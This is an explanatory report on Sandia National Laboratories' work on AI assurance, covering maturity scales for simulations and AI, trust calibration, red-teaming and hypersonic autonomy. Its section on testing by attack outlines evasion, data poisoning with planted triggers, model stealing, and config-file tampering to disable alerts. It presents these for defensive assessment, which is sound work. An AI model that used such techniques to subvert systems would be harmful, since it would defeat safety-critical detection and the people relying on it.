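# Sandia National Laboratories' Research on AI Assurance and High-Consequence Autonomy

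## Why a nuclear weapons laboratory studies trust in AI

Sandia National Laboratories is one of the three laboratories that develop US nuclear weapons. The other two, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, design the nuclear explosives. Sandia engineers most of what surrounds them, including the electronics that arm and fire a weapon, and has to make the parts work as one system. *Efficiency first* (Buntz, 2025) reports that Laura McGill, who became director in spring 2025, described this integration work as the laboratory's core role in a speech to staff. Each year the director signs a letter on the state of the weapons in service, which goes to the Secretary of Energy and ultimately to the president and Congress. McGill considers that certification Sandia's most important responsibility, according to Vigil (2025) in the laboratory's own newspaper.

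National Technology & Engineering Solutions of Sandia, a subsidiary of Honeywell International, runs Sandia National Laboratories under a contract from the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the arm of the Department of Energy in charge of nuclear weapons. The main sites are in Albuquerque, New Mexico, and Livermore, California. The laboratories' *Labs Accomplishments* (2026) also lists sites in Nevada, Texas and Washington, D.C. Sandia spent $5.2 billion in fiscal 2025, according to the Albuquerque Journal's *Sandia director says 'our impact today is real'*.

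Much of the work on AI draws on Laboratory Directed Research and Development (LDRD), a small share of that money which the laboratory allots itself. Sandia National Laboratories' *Laboratory Directed Research and Development 2025 Annual Report* (2026) puts LDRD at $260.6 million, about 5.1% of costs, spread over 536 projects with a median size of $445,000. Problems too big for one such project go to a "Grand Challenge", which funds one large team, or to a mission campaign, a multi-year group of projects meant to carry research from concept to use. Sandia budgeted two recent campaigns, on radiation-hardened electronics and on advanced manufacturing, at $45 million each over seven years. Other campaigns have addressed autonomous hypersonic flight and digital controllers.

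### Trust, trustworthiness and credibility

A high-consequence system is one whose failure could kill many people or threaten a nation. Nuclear weapons are the obvious example. *Predictive Capability Maturity Model for Computational Modeling and Simulation* (Oberkampf, Pilch and Trucano, 2007) adds nuclear power plants and the underground storage of nuclear waste. Assurance means producing evidence that justifies confidence in such a system.

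Sandia's researchers distinguish between trust, trustworthiness and credibility. *Evaluating a Credibility Technical Basis Towards Trusted AI for High Consequence Applications* (Erin Acquesta, 2024) defines trust as a state of the decision maker, who has accepted a model's output as part of the decision. Trustworthiness is a state of the model in which people know its biases, have accounted for them, and can explain its outputs. Credibility is the underlying technical evidence, which consists of verification (checking that the code solves its equations correctly), validation (checking that the equations describe the real thing well enough) and uncertainty quantification (estimating how wrong the output may be and from what causes). A Sandia poster gives red teaming, in which a team acts as an attacker or misuser of the system, as an example of what makes a model trustworthy.

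Credibility is supposed to lead to trustworthiness, which may then earn trust, but trust does not guarantee that a system is trustworthy or credible. An operator who has watched an alarm system get everything right for a month will probably trust it, but may know nothing about how it behaves in snow. Acquesta's slides include a warning about this, and much of Sandia's research is meant to keep people from trusting a system more than the evidence justifies.

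### Why Sandia thinks its problem differs from industry's

In *Sandia's Trusted Artificial Intelligence Strategic Initiative*, prepared for a workshop at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Feddema (2021) listed the laboratory's reasons for studying trust in AI. Acquesta gave nearly the same list in 2024. Data are scarce and incomplete, and models have to extrapolate to conditions outside the data they learned from. Adversaries may interfere. Decisions may have to be made quickly, and the hardware may have to be small, light and use little power.

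Feddema illustrates the list with three examples. People trying to detect counterfeit or ageing weapon parts have very little data, many sources of variation and no physical model to fall back on. Software that recognises military targets is trained on examples that the enemy has probably disguised, and it can't be trained on the equipment and tactics that the enemy saves for an actual war. When the task is detecting nuclear proliferation, there may be no confirmed cases to check an answer against.

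Other fields face each of these conditions too. Hospitals have few cases of rare diseases, banks have adversaries, and phones have small batteries. Facing them all at once is more unusual. Two of them, extrapolation and adversaries, cause most of the difficulty because they undermine the standard check on a learned model, which is to hold back some of the data and test the model on it. That test is informative only if the data the model receives in use resembles the held-back data. Extrapolation means by definition that it doesn't, and an adversary has good reason to make it differ.

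In response, Sandia set up the Trusted AI Strategic Initiative, which coordinates research on the mathematical foundations of AI, efficient and secure systems, and usability and trust. The initiative seems to have grown out of a 2019 white paper. Herrera (2020), a Sandia fellow, told the laboratory's outside advisers that the paper had recommended better quality control and coordination of AI research across Sandia, as well as protection for foundational work. Feddema counted 80 LDRD projects with a significant AI focus in fiscal 2020, roughly 20% of the total. The 2021 count was 126, or 28%, but it also included projects that only made significant use of AI, so some of the growth may come from the wider definition.

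One of the 2021 projects, led by David Stracuzzi, illustrates the initiative's aim. It started from the complaint that people confuse predicting with deciding. A classifier may label a part sound with 90% confidence, but whether to install it also depends on the consequences of a mistake and whether another test is available. The project set out to account for these factors in the decision.

Acquesta's slides state a broader five-year goal of moving "towards a trusted AI certification process". The technical basis they give for such a process is a method that Sandia already had.

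### The scale for simulations

The United States stopped explosive nuclear weapons tests in 1992, and computer simulations have since provided much of the evidence that the weapons still work. The simulations therefore need evidence that they are reliable. Oberkampf and colleagues proposed the Predictive Capability Maturity Model (PCMM), which grades this evidence on six elements, each from 0 to 3. They rejected two views they had heard around them, that the model with the most detailed physics must predict best and that a sufficiently good scientist's simulation needs no further proof. The table lists the six elements with the scores from their worked example.

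| Element | What the assessor asks | Assessed | Required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation and geometric fidelity | What does the model leave out or simplify? | 1 | 2 |
| Physics and material model fidelity | How far do the models rest on physics, and how far on calibration? | 2 | 2 |
| Code verification | Do bugs or poor algorithms corrupt the results? | 1 | 1 |
| Solution verification | Do numerical or human errors corrupt the results? | 0 | 2 |
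| Model validation | How carefully has anyone compared results with experiments? | 1 | 2 |
| Uncertainty quantification and sensitivity analysis | How thoroughly has anyone traced the uncertainties? | 0 | 3 |

At level 0, the evidence is someone's judgement, which is commonly enough for early scoping studies, where little is at stake. Level 1 adds some informal checks and suits decisions of moderate consequence, such as preliminary design. Level 2 requires formal checks on part of the problem and some peer review, and suits high-consequence systems when the decision relies heavily on simulation. Level 3 requires formal checks of essentially everything that matters, with independent review. It suits high-consequence decisions that rely mainly on simulation, such as certifying a system without having tested the whole of it. The required level therefore depends on how bad a failure would be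 and how much the decision relies on the model. A dangerous system with plenty of full-scale test data may need only level 2.

Assessors first score the evidence, with little or no regard to what the project needs. The project then sets its required levels and compares the scores against them. This order makes it harder for a team to let its schedule influence the maturity scores.

There is also a cap. Comparing a simulation with an experiment tells little if bugs or numerical error have contaminated the simulation, so validation and uncertainty quantification may score at most two levels above the weaker of the two verification elements:

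validation, uncertainty ≤ min(code verification, solution verification) + 2

In the example, solution verification is scored 0, which caps uncertainty quantification at 2. The project needs a 3 for uncertainty quantification, and more uncertainty analysis can't achieve that until someone checks the numerical errors.

A high score does not mean that a prediction is accurate. Oberkampf and colleagues imagine a team that starts to analyse uncertainty and finds that variation in weld strength has a large effect. The score rises from 0 to 1 because the decision maker now knows more about how wrong the prediction could be, but the prediction is no more accurate. Oberkampf and colleagues also opposed averaging the six scores, which they compared to calculating a chain's strength by averaging the strengths of its links.

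The scale has known weaknesses. In *Development of a fourth generation predictive capability maturity model*, Hills, Witkowski and colleagues describe it as a tool for eliciting expert opinion, so a score is only as reliable as the experts' judgment. *Predictive Capability Maturity Quantification using Bayesian Network* (2020) objects that the PCMM treats the quality and applicability of data only implicitly, which could make its levels inconsistent. This problem is moderate for a simulation built on physics but would be serious for a model that learns entirely from data.

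### Moving the scale to machine learning

Acquesta's adaptation replaces geometric fidelity with data representation, because a learned model can be no more credible than its training data. It changes physics models to "domain aware", since machine learning is also used far outside physics, where the knowledge worth preserving may be of another kind. It merges the two verification elements into one, "code/solution evaluation", and adds explainability, with the proviso that assessors should also grade the explanation methods. It keeps validation and uncertainty quantification, which Acquesta considers readily transferable.

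Verification transfers poorly to machine learning. *Scientific ML for National Security* (Oldfield, 2023), an earlier version of the same mapping, gives the basic reason: verification checks whether the code solves the equations correctly, and a machine-learning model does not start from equations.

Engineers have a powerful test for ordinary simulation codes because they can know in advance both the right answer and how fast the error should shrink. They choose a solution, work out which problem it solves, and run the code on that problem. They then refine the computational grid and measure the error. If the error behaves like Ch^p, where h is the grid spacing, C a constant and p the order of the method, then halving the spacing with a second-order method (p = 2) should cut the error to a quarter. If the error only halves, the code has a bug or the grid is still too coarse.

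Jakeman, Barba and colleagues (2025) explain in *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning* that most neural networks lack a known rate at which error should fall. There is also no general rule for how much wider or deeper a network should get as the data grow. Training can stall in a local minimum, a setting of the network that no small change improves although a better one exists elsewhere, so the error may level off for reasons unrelated to any bug. Some learned models, such as Gaussian processes, do have usable theory. For the rest, Jakeman and colleagues recommend retraining on different samples of the data and from different random starting points, then reporting how much the error varies. They consider the usual practice of reporting a score on held-out data insufficient.

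Acquesta also notes that under the universal approximation theorem, roughly, a big enough network can approximate any continuous function, but training may not find that network.

If the PCMM's cap carries over to learned models, which Acquesta does not discuss, a network that scores 0 in verification could never get above level 2 in validation or uncertainty, however many experiments its builders ran. Level 3 is the level meant for certification. Calling validation and uncertainty readily transferable also looks optimistic, because Jakeman and colleagues find that problems with verification carry over into calibration and validation. Learned models add errors of their own from finite training data and imperfect training.

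### An epidemic model with a learned correction

Acquesta's worked case is a hybrid, part equations and part network. The simplest epidemic models divide a population of N people into S who can still catch the disease, I who have it and R who have recovered. The number of infected people changes at the rate

dI/dt = βSI/N − γI

where β measures how readily the disease spreads and γ how quickly people recover. In the spring of 2020 this equation missed something large. Governments were putting people in quarantine, and neither term has a quarantine in it. Acquesta's verdict on a baseline model known to leave out part of the real phenomenon is blunt: it is not credible.

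A "universal differential equation" keeps the terms that experts believe in and lets a neural network learn what is missing. Acquesta takes the example from a study of Covid-19 quarantines by Dandekar, Rackauckas and Barbastathis, with curves for Spain, Italy, Russia and the United Kingdom. In simplified form the correction looks like this:

dI/dt = βSI/N − γI − q(t)I

Here q(t), the rate at which quarantine removes infected people from circulation, is the network's output. Training adjusts the network until the computed curve follows the reported one. The error in the model's form shrinks, often by a lot, and the first two terms still contain the epidemiologists' knowledge.

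The network adds new sources of uncertainty to those in the original parameters, β and γ. Its weights and the choice of its architecture are uncertain, and its training introduces numerical error. Some error in the form of the model also remains. Acquesta presents adding up all these uncertainties as an open challenge.

Early in an epidemic nearly everyone is susceptible, so infections grow at a rate of about β − γ − q. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that this rate is 0.1 per day and γ is 0.1. Then β = 0.3 with q = 0.1 fits the case counts as well as β = 0.4 with q = 0.2. The government wants to know how fast infections will grow if it lifts the quarantine, which reduces q to zero. The past counts aren't enough to predict this, because infections would double every 3.5 days under the first set of values and every 2.3 days under the second.

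Sandia uses the same construction in weapons work. *AI for Security* (Oldfield, 2022) describes models of polymer foams and 3D-printed metals. For these materials, the traditional equations have errors too large for nuclear deterrence problems, and purely learned models need more data than anyone has. Sandia keeps the equations and trains a correction on the sparse measurements.

### What became of the certification goal

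As far as the public record shows, Sandia has not yet developed a general process for certifying AI. Darling, Milewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Certifying Trustworthy Machine Learning*, described such a process as something still to be developed. They judged existing credibility assessments "necessary but insufficient", partly because people outside machine learning cannot interpret them. In July 2025 Stracuzzi, by then leader of the initiative, gave a talk on five years of its work. The announcement, INCOSE's *A Systems Perspective on Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (2025), refers to an "effort to develop a certification process" and says the talk will discuss the remaining research gaps. Sandia researchers have also led work on the Trust Calibration Maturity Model, which rates AI systems but does not certify them.

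Sandia's goal may have shifted slightly. One version of the web page *Artificial Intelligence at Sandia* lists "trusted AI" among the laboratory's main lines of work, and another, apparently later, lists "secure AI" instead. This is weak evidence of a shift, since the LDRD report of April 2026 still calls trusted AI tools a "differentiating thrust" of Sandia's research.

The fullest public account of the state of certification is a January 2026 proposal, *Toward Maturity-Based Certification of Embodied AI*. In it, Darling, Hesu and colleagues (2026) outline a maturity scale for AI with a physical presence, such as drones and autonomous vehicles. They propose five levels for robustness, from a few informal tests to mathematical proofs about the whole system. Their trial case is a system that spots drones in images. They measure the model's uncertainty, generate artificial images similar to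 those with high uncertainty, retrain the model and measure again. So far they have found that the model is less likely to be right when its uncertainty is high.

That is encouraging, and a certifier would need it to hold, but certification would require much more. Darling and colleagues list as open questions how much uncertainty should make the system raise an alert or refuse to answer, how to turn "unsure about forests at dusk" into a score, and how much testing is enough.

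## How Sandia rates and attack-tests machine-learning systems

*The Trust Calibration Maturity Model for Characterizing and Communicating Trustworthiness* (Steinmetz, Naugle and colleagues, 2025) describes a scale for rating AI systems. Seven of its nine authors work at Sandia and the other two at Los Alamos. The paper had already given one answer to a question that Darling and colleagues, also at Sandia, asked in 2026 about how to turn evidence about an AI system into a score. Calibrating trust means trusting a system as much as it deserves and no more. The evidence for this is usually in long research papers that decision-makers are unlikely to read, so the Trust Calibration Maturity Model (TCMM) reduces it to five scores, each from 1 to 4.

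The scores apply to a system doing a particular task. A chatbot that is good enough for a curious student may not be good enough for a nuclear nonproliferation analyst. A language model can summarise, brainstorm and answer questions, but an analyst may need only one of these abilities for one part of a job. Assessors therefore begin by naming the user's job and the part of it that the AI supports, which Steinmetz and colleagues call the target task.

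Level 1 means that nobody has addressed a dimension in a way that helps the user decide how far to trust the system. Level 2 means basic steps, level 3 means systematic analysis, and level 4 means comprehensive analysis that includes the person using the system. For performance, level 2 requires a measurement on a task similar to the target task. Level 3 requires systematic measurement on the target task itself and at least one estimate of uncertainty. Level 4 also requires identifying the sources of that uncertainty and measuring how well the person and the system do the user's job together. A system must meet every criterion of a level to reach it, so one gap can lower an otherwise high score. Steinmetz and colleagues consider level 4 an aspiration for most systems, and often not the right target.

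The performance score measures how well people know the system's performance, not how good that performance is. A model that is right 60% of the time could reach level 4 if someone has measured its failures thoroughly, while one that is right 99.9% of the time would score 1 if nobody has tested it.

The TCMM resembles the older PCMM for simulations in this respect, but it is less strict. Assessors score each dimension independently, so one score doesn't cap another. No rule sets the level that a dangerous use requires. Developers and users must agree on that level, and they may decide that some criteria are irrelevant to their case.

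### Two systems scored

Steinmetz and colleagues score two systems as examples. In the first, an imaginary analyst reads reports of site visits to judge whether a country is complying with its nonproliferation agreements, and asks ChatGPT (GPT-4 Turbo without web access) nuclear science questions.

The second system is a set of neural networks based on PhaseNet, which marks when the primary and secondary waves of a seismic event reach a sensor. Analysts need these "picks" to locate the event and to tell an earthquake from a mining explosion. The networks were trained on Italian recordings, and their target task is to pick waves offline from events in Italy.

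| Dimension | What assessors ask | ChatGPT | PhaseNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance characterisation | How well has anyone measured performance on this task? | 2 | 3 |
| Bias and robustness | Has anyone measured systematic errors, and the effect of changed conditions? | 2 | 1 |
| Transparency | Can users understand and predict what the system does? | 1 | 2 |
| Safety and security | What prevents harm from the system, and harm to it? | 2 | 1 |
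| Usability | How well does the interface suit its users? | 3 | 1 |

On performance, ChatGPT had public results, including 32nd place on a science benchmark, but none on nuclear science. It also gave users no measure of uncertainty. NuclearQA, a suitable 100-question test, already existed, and running it would have improved the evidence. PhaseNet's developers had measured its performance on the target task and used disagreement among the networks to estimate uncertainty. PhaseNet's higher score means that its users have a better idea of how many mistakes to expect, not necessarily that it makes fewer.

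PhaseNet scores 1 for bias and robustness. Researchers had identified sources of bias and measured the bias in the data, which met most of the criteria for level 2, but nobody had calculated robustness, and a system must meet every criterion to reach a level. Adding noise to the recordings and measuring the effect would be a first step towards a higher score. ChatGPT scores 2 because researchers had explored its biases and robustness, though not for nuclear science, and because it warns users about some limits, such as the date when its training data end.

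Steinmetz and colleagues give ChatGPT a 1 for transparency. It can explain its answers when asked, but the explanations come after the fact and may not match how it produced the answers. Users cannot examine its weights, the learned numbers that determine its output, and without web access it cannot cite sources for specific claims. PhaseNet gets a 2 because users can access its weights and see results broken down by region, so an expert can form a rough idea of its behaviour by experimenting.

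ChatGPT's guardrails and red teaming meet parts of level 3 for safety and security. However, the analyst's questions go to OpenAI, which counts as an untrusted third party in this example, and ChatGPT's training data are private. PhaseNet's training data are public, but it has no guardrails and its developers had not considered security. It also scores 1 for usability because users need to know Python, although an existing interface called SeisBench could raise that to 2 with little work.

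PhaseNet's three scores of 1 may matter little to a seismologist working offline, who has no obvious need for guardrails against misuse. ChatGPT's single 1 is a bigger concern for a nonproliferation analyst who needs to justify every conclusion. Adding up the scores, which would give ChatGPT 10 and PhaseNet 8, would therefore be a mistake. Oberkampf and colleagues opposed averaging in the PCMM for the same reason.

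GPT-4 Turbo is now several generations old, so its benchmark rankings are out of date. Some of the reasons for its other scores would still apply to a newer closed model. The new model's weights would be private, and users of the commercial service would still send every question to the provider. An organisation might avoid sending questions to the provider by running the model on computers it controls, but secret training data would keep the safety and security score at 2. The performance score would be easier to raise, because anyone can ask a new model nuclear questions, and repeat each one to estimate how much the answers vary, without access to the model's internals.

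The transparency score also depends on whether one uses the TCMM's table or the accompanying text. In the table, a system is at level 1 if its weights are inaccessible. In the text, level 2 requires only that users have a coarse understanding of the system and that developers can examine its workings. Steinmetz and colleagues cite as promising some research in which Anthropic's researchers found patterns inside Claude 3 Sonnet that correspond to concepts such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Claude 3 Sonnet is a closed model, so only its developer can look inside it. It would score 1 by the table and perhaps 2 by the text.

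Steinmetz and colleagues admit that the criteria are partly subjective, which they attribute to designing the scale for broad use. They argue that no single maturity model can fit every application, and that they have found this one "tremendously useful" in conversations between developers and users. That is a reasonable defence of the scale as an aid to conversation, but it is less convincing for another use they propose, in which developers specify the levels a system has to reach, because experts could disagree about whether it has reached them. ChatGPT, for example, was rated 3 for usability, a level that requires established usability testing. The justification mentions only an intuitive interface, documentation, customisation and user feedback, so a second expert could reasonably have given it a 2.

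### When users tune the algorithm to agree with them

An experiment led by Laura Matzen at Sandia gives some reason to doubt the TCMM's assumption that better-informed users will trust a system more appropriately. Participants analyzed seismic data with help from an algorithm, according to Sandia's LDRD report for 2025. The researchers varied the algorithm's transparency and its interactivity, including whether participants could change its parameters.

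Participants who could change the parameters often chose settings that matched their mistaken assumptions about the data. The algorithm then produced a wrong answer that agreed with them, and they trusted it highly. More generally, people's trust in the algorithm was often uncorrelated with whether it improved their performance.

Suppose an analyst mistakes a faint wobble in a recording for the first wave of an earthquake, then lowers the detection threshold until the algorithm marks the wobble too. The algorithm's detection does not independently confirm the analyst's judgment, because the analyst chose the setting that produced it.

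Sandia's published account of the experiment is three short paragraphs long. It omits the sample size, the effect sizes and whether the participants were seismologists, so "often" could mean a third of them or nearly all. No full paper on the experiment appears to be public, but some of its researchers also worked on two related publications. *Building an R Shiny App to Measure the Impact of Transparency*, by Tuft, Sorge and colleagues, describes software apparently meant for this experiment. *Trust Us*, by Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen (2024), proposes a simple model connecting the two most commonly cited definitions of trust. This is probably the "novel model" that the LDRD report credits to the project.

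If the result holds up, it is a problem for any scheme that relies on informing users. A scorecard describes the system as its developers tested it, so the measurements behind the scores may no longer apply once a user changes the settings. The TCMM also rewards adaptability, although the freedom to adjust the algorithm allowed people to mislead themselves in Matzen's experiment. ChatGPT's customisation options counted in favour of its usability score, and level 4 requires an adaptive interface tailored to the individual analyst.

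The TCMM's remedy is to measure how well users do the whole job with the system's help, but it requires this only at level 4, which most systems aren't expected to reach. Matzen's result suggests doing this much earlier for tools with adjustable settings. The result doesn't show that a TCMM scorecard would fail, because the experiment tested transparency and interactivity and, judging from the account, didn't give anyone a scorecard.

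How a scorecard looks may also matter. In another project led by Matzen, non-experts used maps to judge wildfire risk, and members of the Nuclear Emergency Support Team, which advises responders after a radiological accident or attack, used maps to judge radiological risk. Sandia reports that different ways of drawing a map consistently changed how risky the situation seemed to both groups. The way a row of scores is presented could similarly change how risky a system seems, particularly if a reader takes "level 3" for a grade of the system itself.

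### Testing by attack

The higher levels of the TCMM cover whether anyone has red-teamed the system. Smith, Martinez and colleagues, all at Sandia, had already set out a red-teaming procedure in *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components* (2023). They adapted it from typical practice, for which they cite IDART, an existing Sandia method.

Ordinary testing compares a system with its specification. Smith (2023), in *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Artificial Intelligence Components*, explains that an assessment of this kind looks for weaknesses even in a system that meets every requirement. An ordinary test of a learned model might check its score on held-back data and confirm that certain defences are in place. The assessors want to know how it performs on real-world data and whether attacks on it succeed. There are eight steps:

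1. **Define the goal and scope.** The assessors and the system's owners agree on the rules, work out what an attacker would want, and rate the owners' concerns by their consequences.
2. **Staff the team.** It needs experts in machine learning and in attacks on it who also understand the system's field.
3. **Gather information.** Before touching the system, the team reads the documentation, interviews the developers if possible, and searches public sources for ways to subvert the technique.
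4. **Discover and scan.** The team finds out where data enter, where results leave and where the configuration files are. It also checks whether the system really contains a machine-learning component.
5. **Assess vulnerabilities and performance.** The team identifies weaknesses and plans how to test them.
6. **Exploit them.** The team carries out the attacks and performance tests, and records the effects along with anything it did not test.
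7. **Analyse the impact.** The team relates what it found to the owners' concerns from the first step, ranks the surprises and proposes remedies. It can return to any earlier step if it finds a gap.
8. **Report.** The report has to be detailed enough for others to reproduce the work, and has to say which missing resources limited it.

The fifth and sixth steps follow three lines of assessment, one of which covers the supporting infrastructure. In a hypothetical camera system that alerts guards when a person approaches a fence, an intruder who can edit a configuration file might raise the alert threshold or replace the saved model with another, without knowing anything about machine learning. Smith and colleagues assume that a separate team is assessing the cybersecurity of the whole system, so this line covers only what could affect the machine-learning component.

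The assessors also examine the model's performance. A model trained on summer images may miss people in snow even without an attacker. The assessors inspect the training data, compare it with samples from where the model will be used, review the code and, if they can, retrain the model themselves. They also look for "concept drift", a gradual change in the world that makes a model out of date. For example, a model that recognises vehicles will eventually have to recognise ones that didn't exist when it was trained.

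The remaining line is adversarial machine learning, the study of deliberate attacks on learned models and their data. Smith and colleagues describe four types:

- **Evasion** alters an input so that the model gets it wrong. Researchers have printed a pattern on a T-shirt that hides its wearer from software that detects people.
- **Subversion**, or poisoning, corrupts the training data. It may simply make the model worse, or plant a trigger, so that a stop sign with a certain sticker on it registers as a different sign.
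- **Stealing** uses repeated, carefully chosen queries to copy a model or to learn about the data behind it, which may be sensitive.
- **Misuse** turns a working model to a harmful purpose, such as making fake videos for political disinformation.

Smith's slides suggest rating adversarial risks by how easy, stealthy and feasible an attack is, and how much it affects the analysis. Smith and colleagues wrote that the proposed defences had achieved limited success. They added that proper testing may in some cases favour a simpler model that still does the job and is easier to assess.

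The performance line also has a rubric with four rows. The last row, headed "model trust", concerns what this report calls trustworthiness. The table summarizes the criteria.

| What assessors rate | High risk | Medium risk | Low risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representative datasets | Developers withhold the data, or the data are badly biased or unlike those in use | Data largely match those in use, with known gaps and plans to fix them | Data match, and experts have reviewed them |
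| Model evaluation | Several basic failings, such as a measure that misses the mission's goals or results nobody can reproduce | Results are reproducible, but the criteria or the environment remain uncertain | Clear criteria, a well-understood environment and reproducible results |
| Deployed model evaluation | Nobody has listed the risks of change or monitors for it | Someone has listed the risks, but monitoring or a way to adapt is missing | The team checks incoming data against its training assumptions and can update the model |
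| Model trust | No defences against attack, no explanations and no measure of uncertainty | At least one of: expert-checked explanations, defences, a measure of uncertainty | All three |

The medium grade in the last row is generous. A model with no defences can get it by attaching an uncertainty estimate to its outputs, if the assessors judge that this matters most for the mission. That would be a poor judgement for the fence camera, which is there to detect intruders.

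The procedure also requires a lot of access. Smith and colleagues rate the training data, evaluation data, machine-learning source code and trained model as critical to the assessment overall, meaning that a team cannot complete it satisfactorily without them. They allow substitutes where necessary, and ideally the assessment would start before the system enters service. A customer of a commercial chatbot normally has none of the four, and withheld data are enough for a high-risk rating in the first row. A closed model therefore rates poorly for much the same reason that GPT-4 scored 1 for transparency in the TCMM.

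Neither the paper nor Smith's slides include a completed assessment. They give no figures for how long one takes or what it costs, and no evidence on whether two teams would find the same weaknesses in the same system. Owners of assessed systems have a reason to keep the results private, since a good report would explain how to defeat the system.

Sandia's work on adversarial machine learning in 2025 and 2026 is hard to trace from public sources. No project title in the fiscal 2025 LDRD report mentions the subject, but the report highlights only some of that year's projects, and some of the work may be classified. The TCMM paper partly shows how the researchers' concerns have widened. Besides poisoning, evasion and model theft, Steinmetz and colleagues list attacks that exhaust a system's resources. They also warn about large general-purpose models that outside companies run as a service.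 Customers often can't inspect the training data or the algorithms, and what they type goes to the provider's computers.

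## Autonomous hypersonic flight and the assurance of digital controllers

Two of Sandia's mission campaigns apply its interest in assurance to specific kinds of machines. Autonomy for Hypersonics, which ran from 2017 to 2024, developed software, some of it learned, for vehicles that fly faster than a mile per second. Digital Assurance for High Consequence Systems (DAHCS), which is still running, looks for ways to show that the small computers inside weapons, satellites and power plants will work. Sandia has published almost no evidence of assurance from the hypersonics campaign. DAHCS is entirely about assurance, but for conventional controllers rather than learned models.

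### Flight plans in minutes

A hypersonic boost-glide vehicle goes up on a rocket, separates, and glides through the upper atmosphere on its momentum. Planning one test launch takes weeks. When Sandia National Laboratories announced Autonomy New Mexico (AutonomyNM), a coalition with eight universities, it hoped that software could produce a flight plan in minutes for a person to review and approve. In flight, the vehicle would correct its course within milliseconds if conditions changed, and a person monitoring it could turn the correction off. The coalition wanted to cut 12 hours of calculation to one millisecond on a small onboard computer.

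A person can examine a plan before launch but cannot review a correction made in milliseconds. The off switch helps only if the person notices a problem in time.

Sandia National Laboratories reported the campaign's budget as $35 million in *Autonomy New Mexico interns build drones to test hypersonic tech* and as $40 million in *Catch me if you can?*, which appeared after the campaign ended. Sandia also found more than $40 million from other agencies to continue the work.

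Engineers often describe an autonomous machine as a loop of sensing its surroundings, deciding what to do, and acting. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *A4H Abstract* (2021), hypersonic vehicles already fly autonomously but have little ability to perceive their surroundings and adapt. The A4H campaign worked on all three parts of the loop. One project combined navigation with guidance, so that a vehicle would favour routes where its sensors could best determine its position. Another studied how operators, commanders and planning software could keep a shared understanding of the situation.

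Companies have spent heavily on the same loop for self-driving cars. In *Autonomy for Hypersonics*, McEntire (2021) explained why defence researchers cannot apply the results directly. Cars operate in structured surroundings, and their developers have large sets of labelled examples. A car can usually rely on satellite positioning and a network connection, and it often needs to recognise only a class of object, such as "pedestrian". Defence systems face adversaries and scarce data, may have no connection, and may have to identify an object precisely. McEntire also listed a large tolerance for error among the advantages of commercial systems. This is debatable for cars, although a car, unlike a glider, can at least slow down or stop when its software is uncertain.

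McEntire's slides set out a sequence of tests that starts in simulation, moves to a slow aircraft, and then to a rocket experiment at hypersonic speed. The first slow aircraft were two drones built by interns, which flew at about 5 mph. The drones compared camera images with an internal 3D map to find their position, flew to given coordinates, and recognised and landed on a target.

### Teaching a small aircraft to reach a point

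The campaign's most detailed public result on learned guidance concerns a small electric flying wing called the Zagi. In *Effectiveness of Warm-Start PPO for Guidance with Highly Constrained Nonlinear Fixed-Wing Dynamics*, Coletti, Williams and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts its behaviour according to the rewards it receives. The task was to reach a point from a random position, speed and orientation. This is hard because a fixed-wing aircraft cannot hover and must roll to turn, which also affects its height.

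A neural network chose the heading, sideslip, altitude and speed. A conventional controller converted these commands into movements of the control surfaces and throttle, and limited the commanded roll to 45 degrees. The network received a reward of 1 for reaching the target and a penalty of 1 for each impossible command, such as a negative airspeed. It also received a small penalty at every step, which grew with the vehicle's distance from the target and the roughness of its flight.

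The learning method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), limits how much the network's behaviour (its "policy") can change in one update. It seeks to maximise the average of

min(rA, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A)

where A measures how much better an action turned out than expected, and r is the probability of that action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. The "clip" function keeps r between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Coletti and colleagues set ε at 0.05, so once a good action has become 5% more likely, making it likelier still brings no further gain in that update.

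Networks trained with PPO alone rarely found the target, so they had few successes to learn from. The researchers therefore gave some networks a "warm start" by first training them to imitate a hand-written guidance rule, minimising the average squared difference between the networks' commands and the rule's. When the target is behind the aircraft and too close to turn towards, the rule makes the aircraft fly on until it has room to turn, a step that is hard to discover by trial and error.

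The team trained ten policies with PPO alone, ten with a short warm start alone and ten with both. Training with both took about four hours on a laptop processor. The team tested each policy from 64 random starting conditions. On average, policies trained with PPO alone reached the target 2% of the time, those trained with the warm start alone 32%, and those trained with both 57%.

Of the ten combined policies behind the 57% average, five averaged 95%, while four averaged 10% and tended to circle the target. The method therefore doesn't reliably produce a good policy, so each one needs testing. The table shows how the best policy from each method performed in four tests.

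| Guidance | Standard test | Wider range of starts | Jittering target | Moving target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random commands | 3.1% | 1.6% | 3.1% | 1.6% |
| PPO alone | 3.1% | 3.1% | 4.7% | 1.6% |
| Warm start alone | 60.9% | 57.8% | 51.6% | 9.4% |
| Warm start and PPO | 100% | 100% | 98.4% | 37.5% |
| Hand-written rule | 100% | 100% | 100% | 61.2% |

The best learned policy roughly matched the rule it had imitated in three tests and did much worse in the fourth, probably because it had never trained on a moving target. Some learned policies found tighter turns and shorter paths than the rule did. Coletti and colleagues argue that the method is most valuable for tasks for which nobody has a good rule, such as avoiding obstacles or flying as a team. Because a warm start needs a rule to imitate, they propose, but don't test, starting with policies like these and retraining them on the harder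 tasks.

Even a 100% success rate is weak evidence for a high-consequence system. A policy that fails on average once in 25 flights would still succeed in all 64 about 7% of the time, and the team had picked this policy as the best of ten. The simulation also had no wind, and outside the jitter test the policy received its target's exact position. As evidence about a hypersonic vehicle, the study would score at most 2 for performance on Sandia's Trust Calibration Maturity Model, the score for measurements on a similar task.

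### What flew

A video accompanying the paper includes a real flight with a neural network in the loop, but the paper reports no measurements from it. McEntire described a hypersonic wind-tunnel test in which a control system worked in real time. By late 2021, the campaign had also moved planning software and control algorithms into customer-funded test flights. The public accounts do not describe how the algorithms performed. Sandia later built the hypersonic target for a missile-defence test off Hawaii. Its announcement mentions the campaign but does not state that the target used the campaign's software.

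Sandia National Laboratories' *Autonomy for Hypersonics Mission Campaign* calls for research into mathematics and tools for assuring that artificial training data produce robust and secure algorithms. Sandia does not appear to have published such tools from this campaign, or an assurance argument for any of its learned software. Some of that work may be classified.

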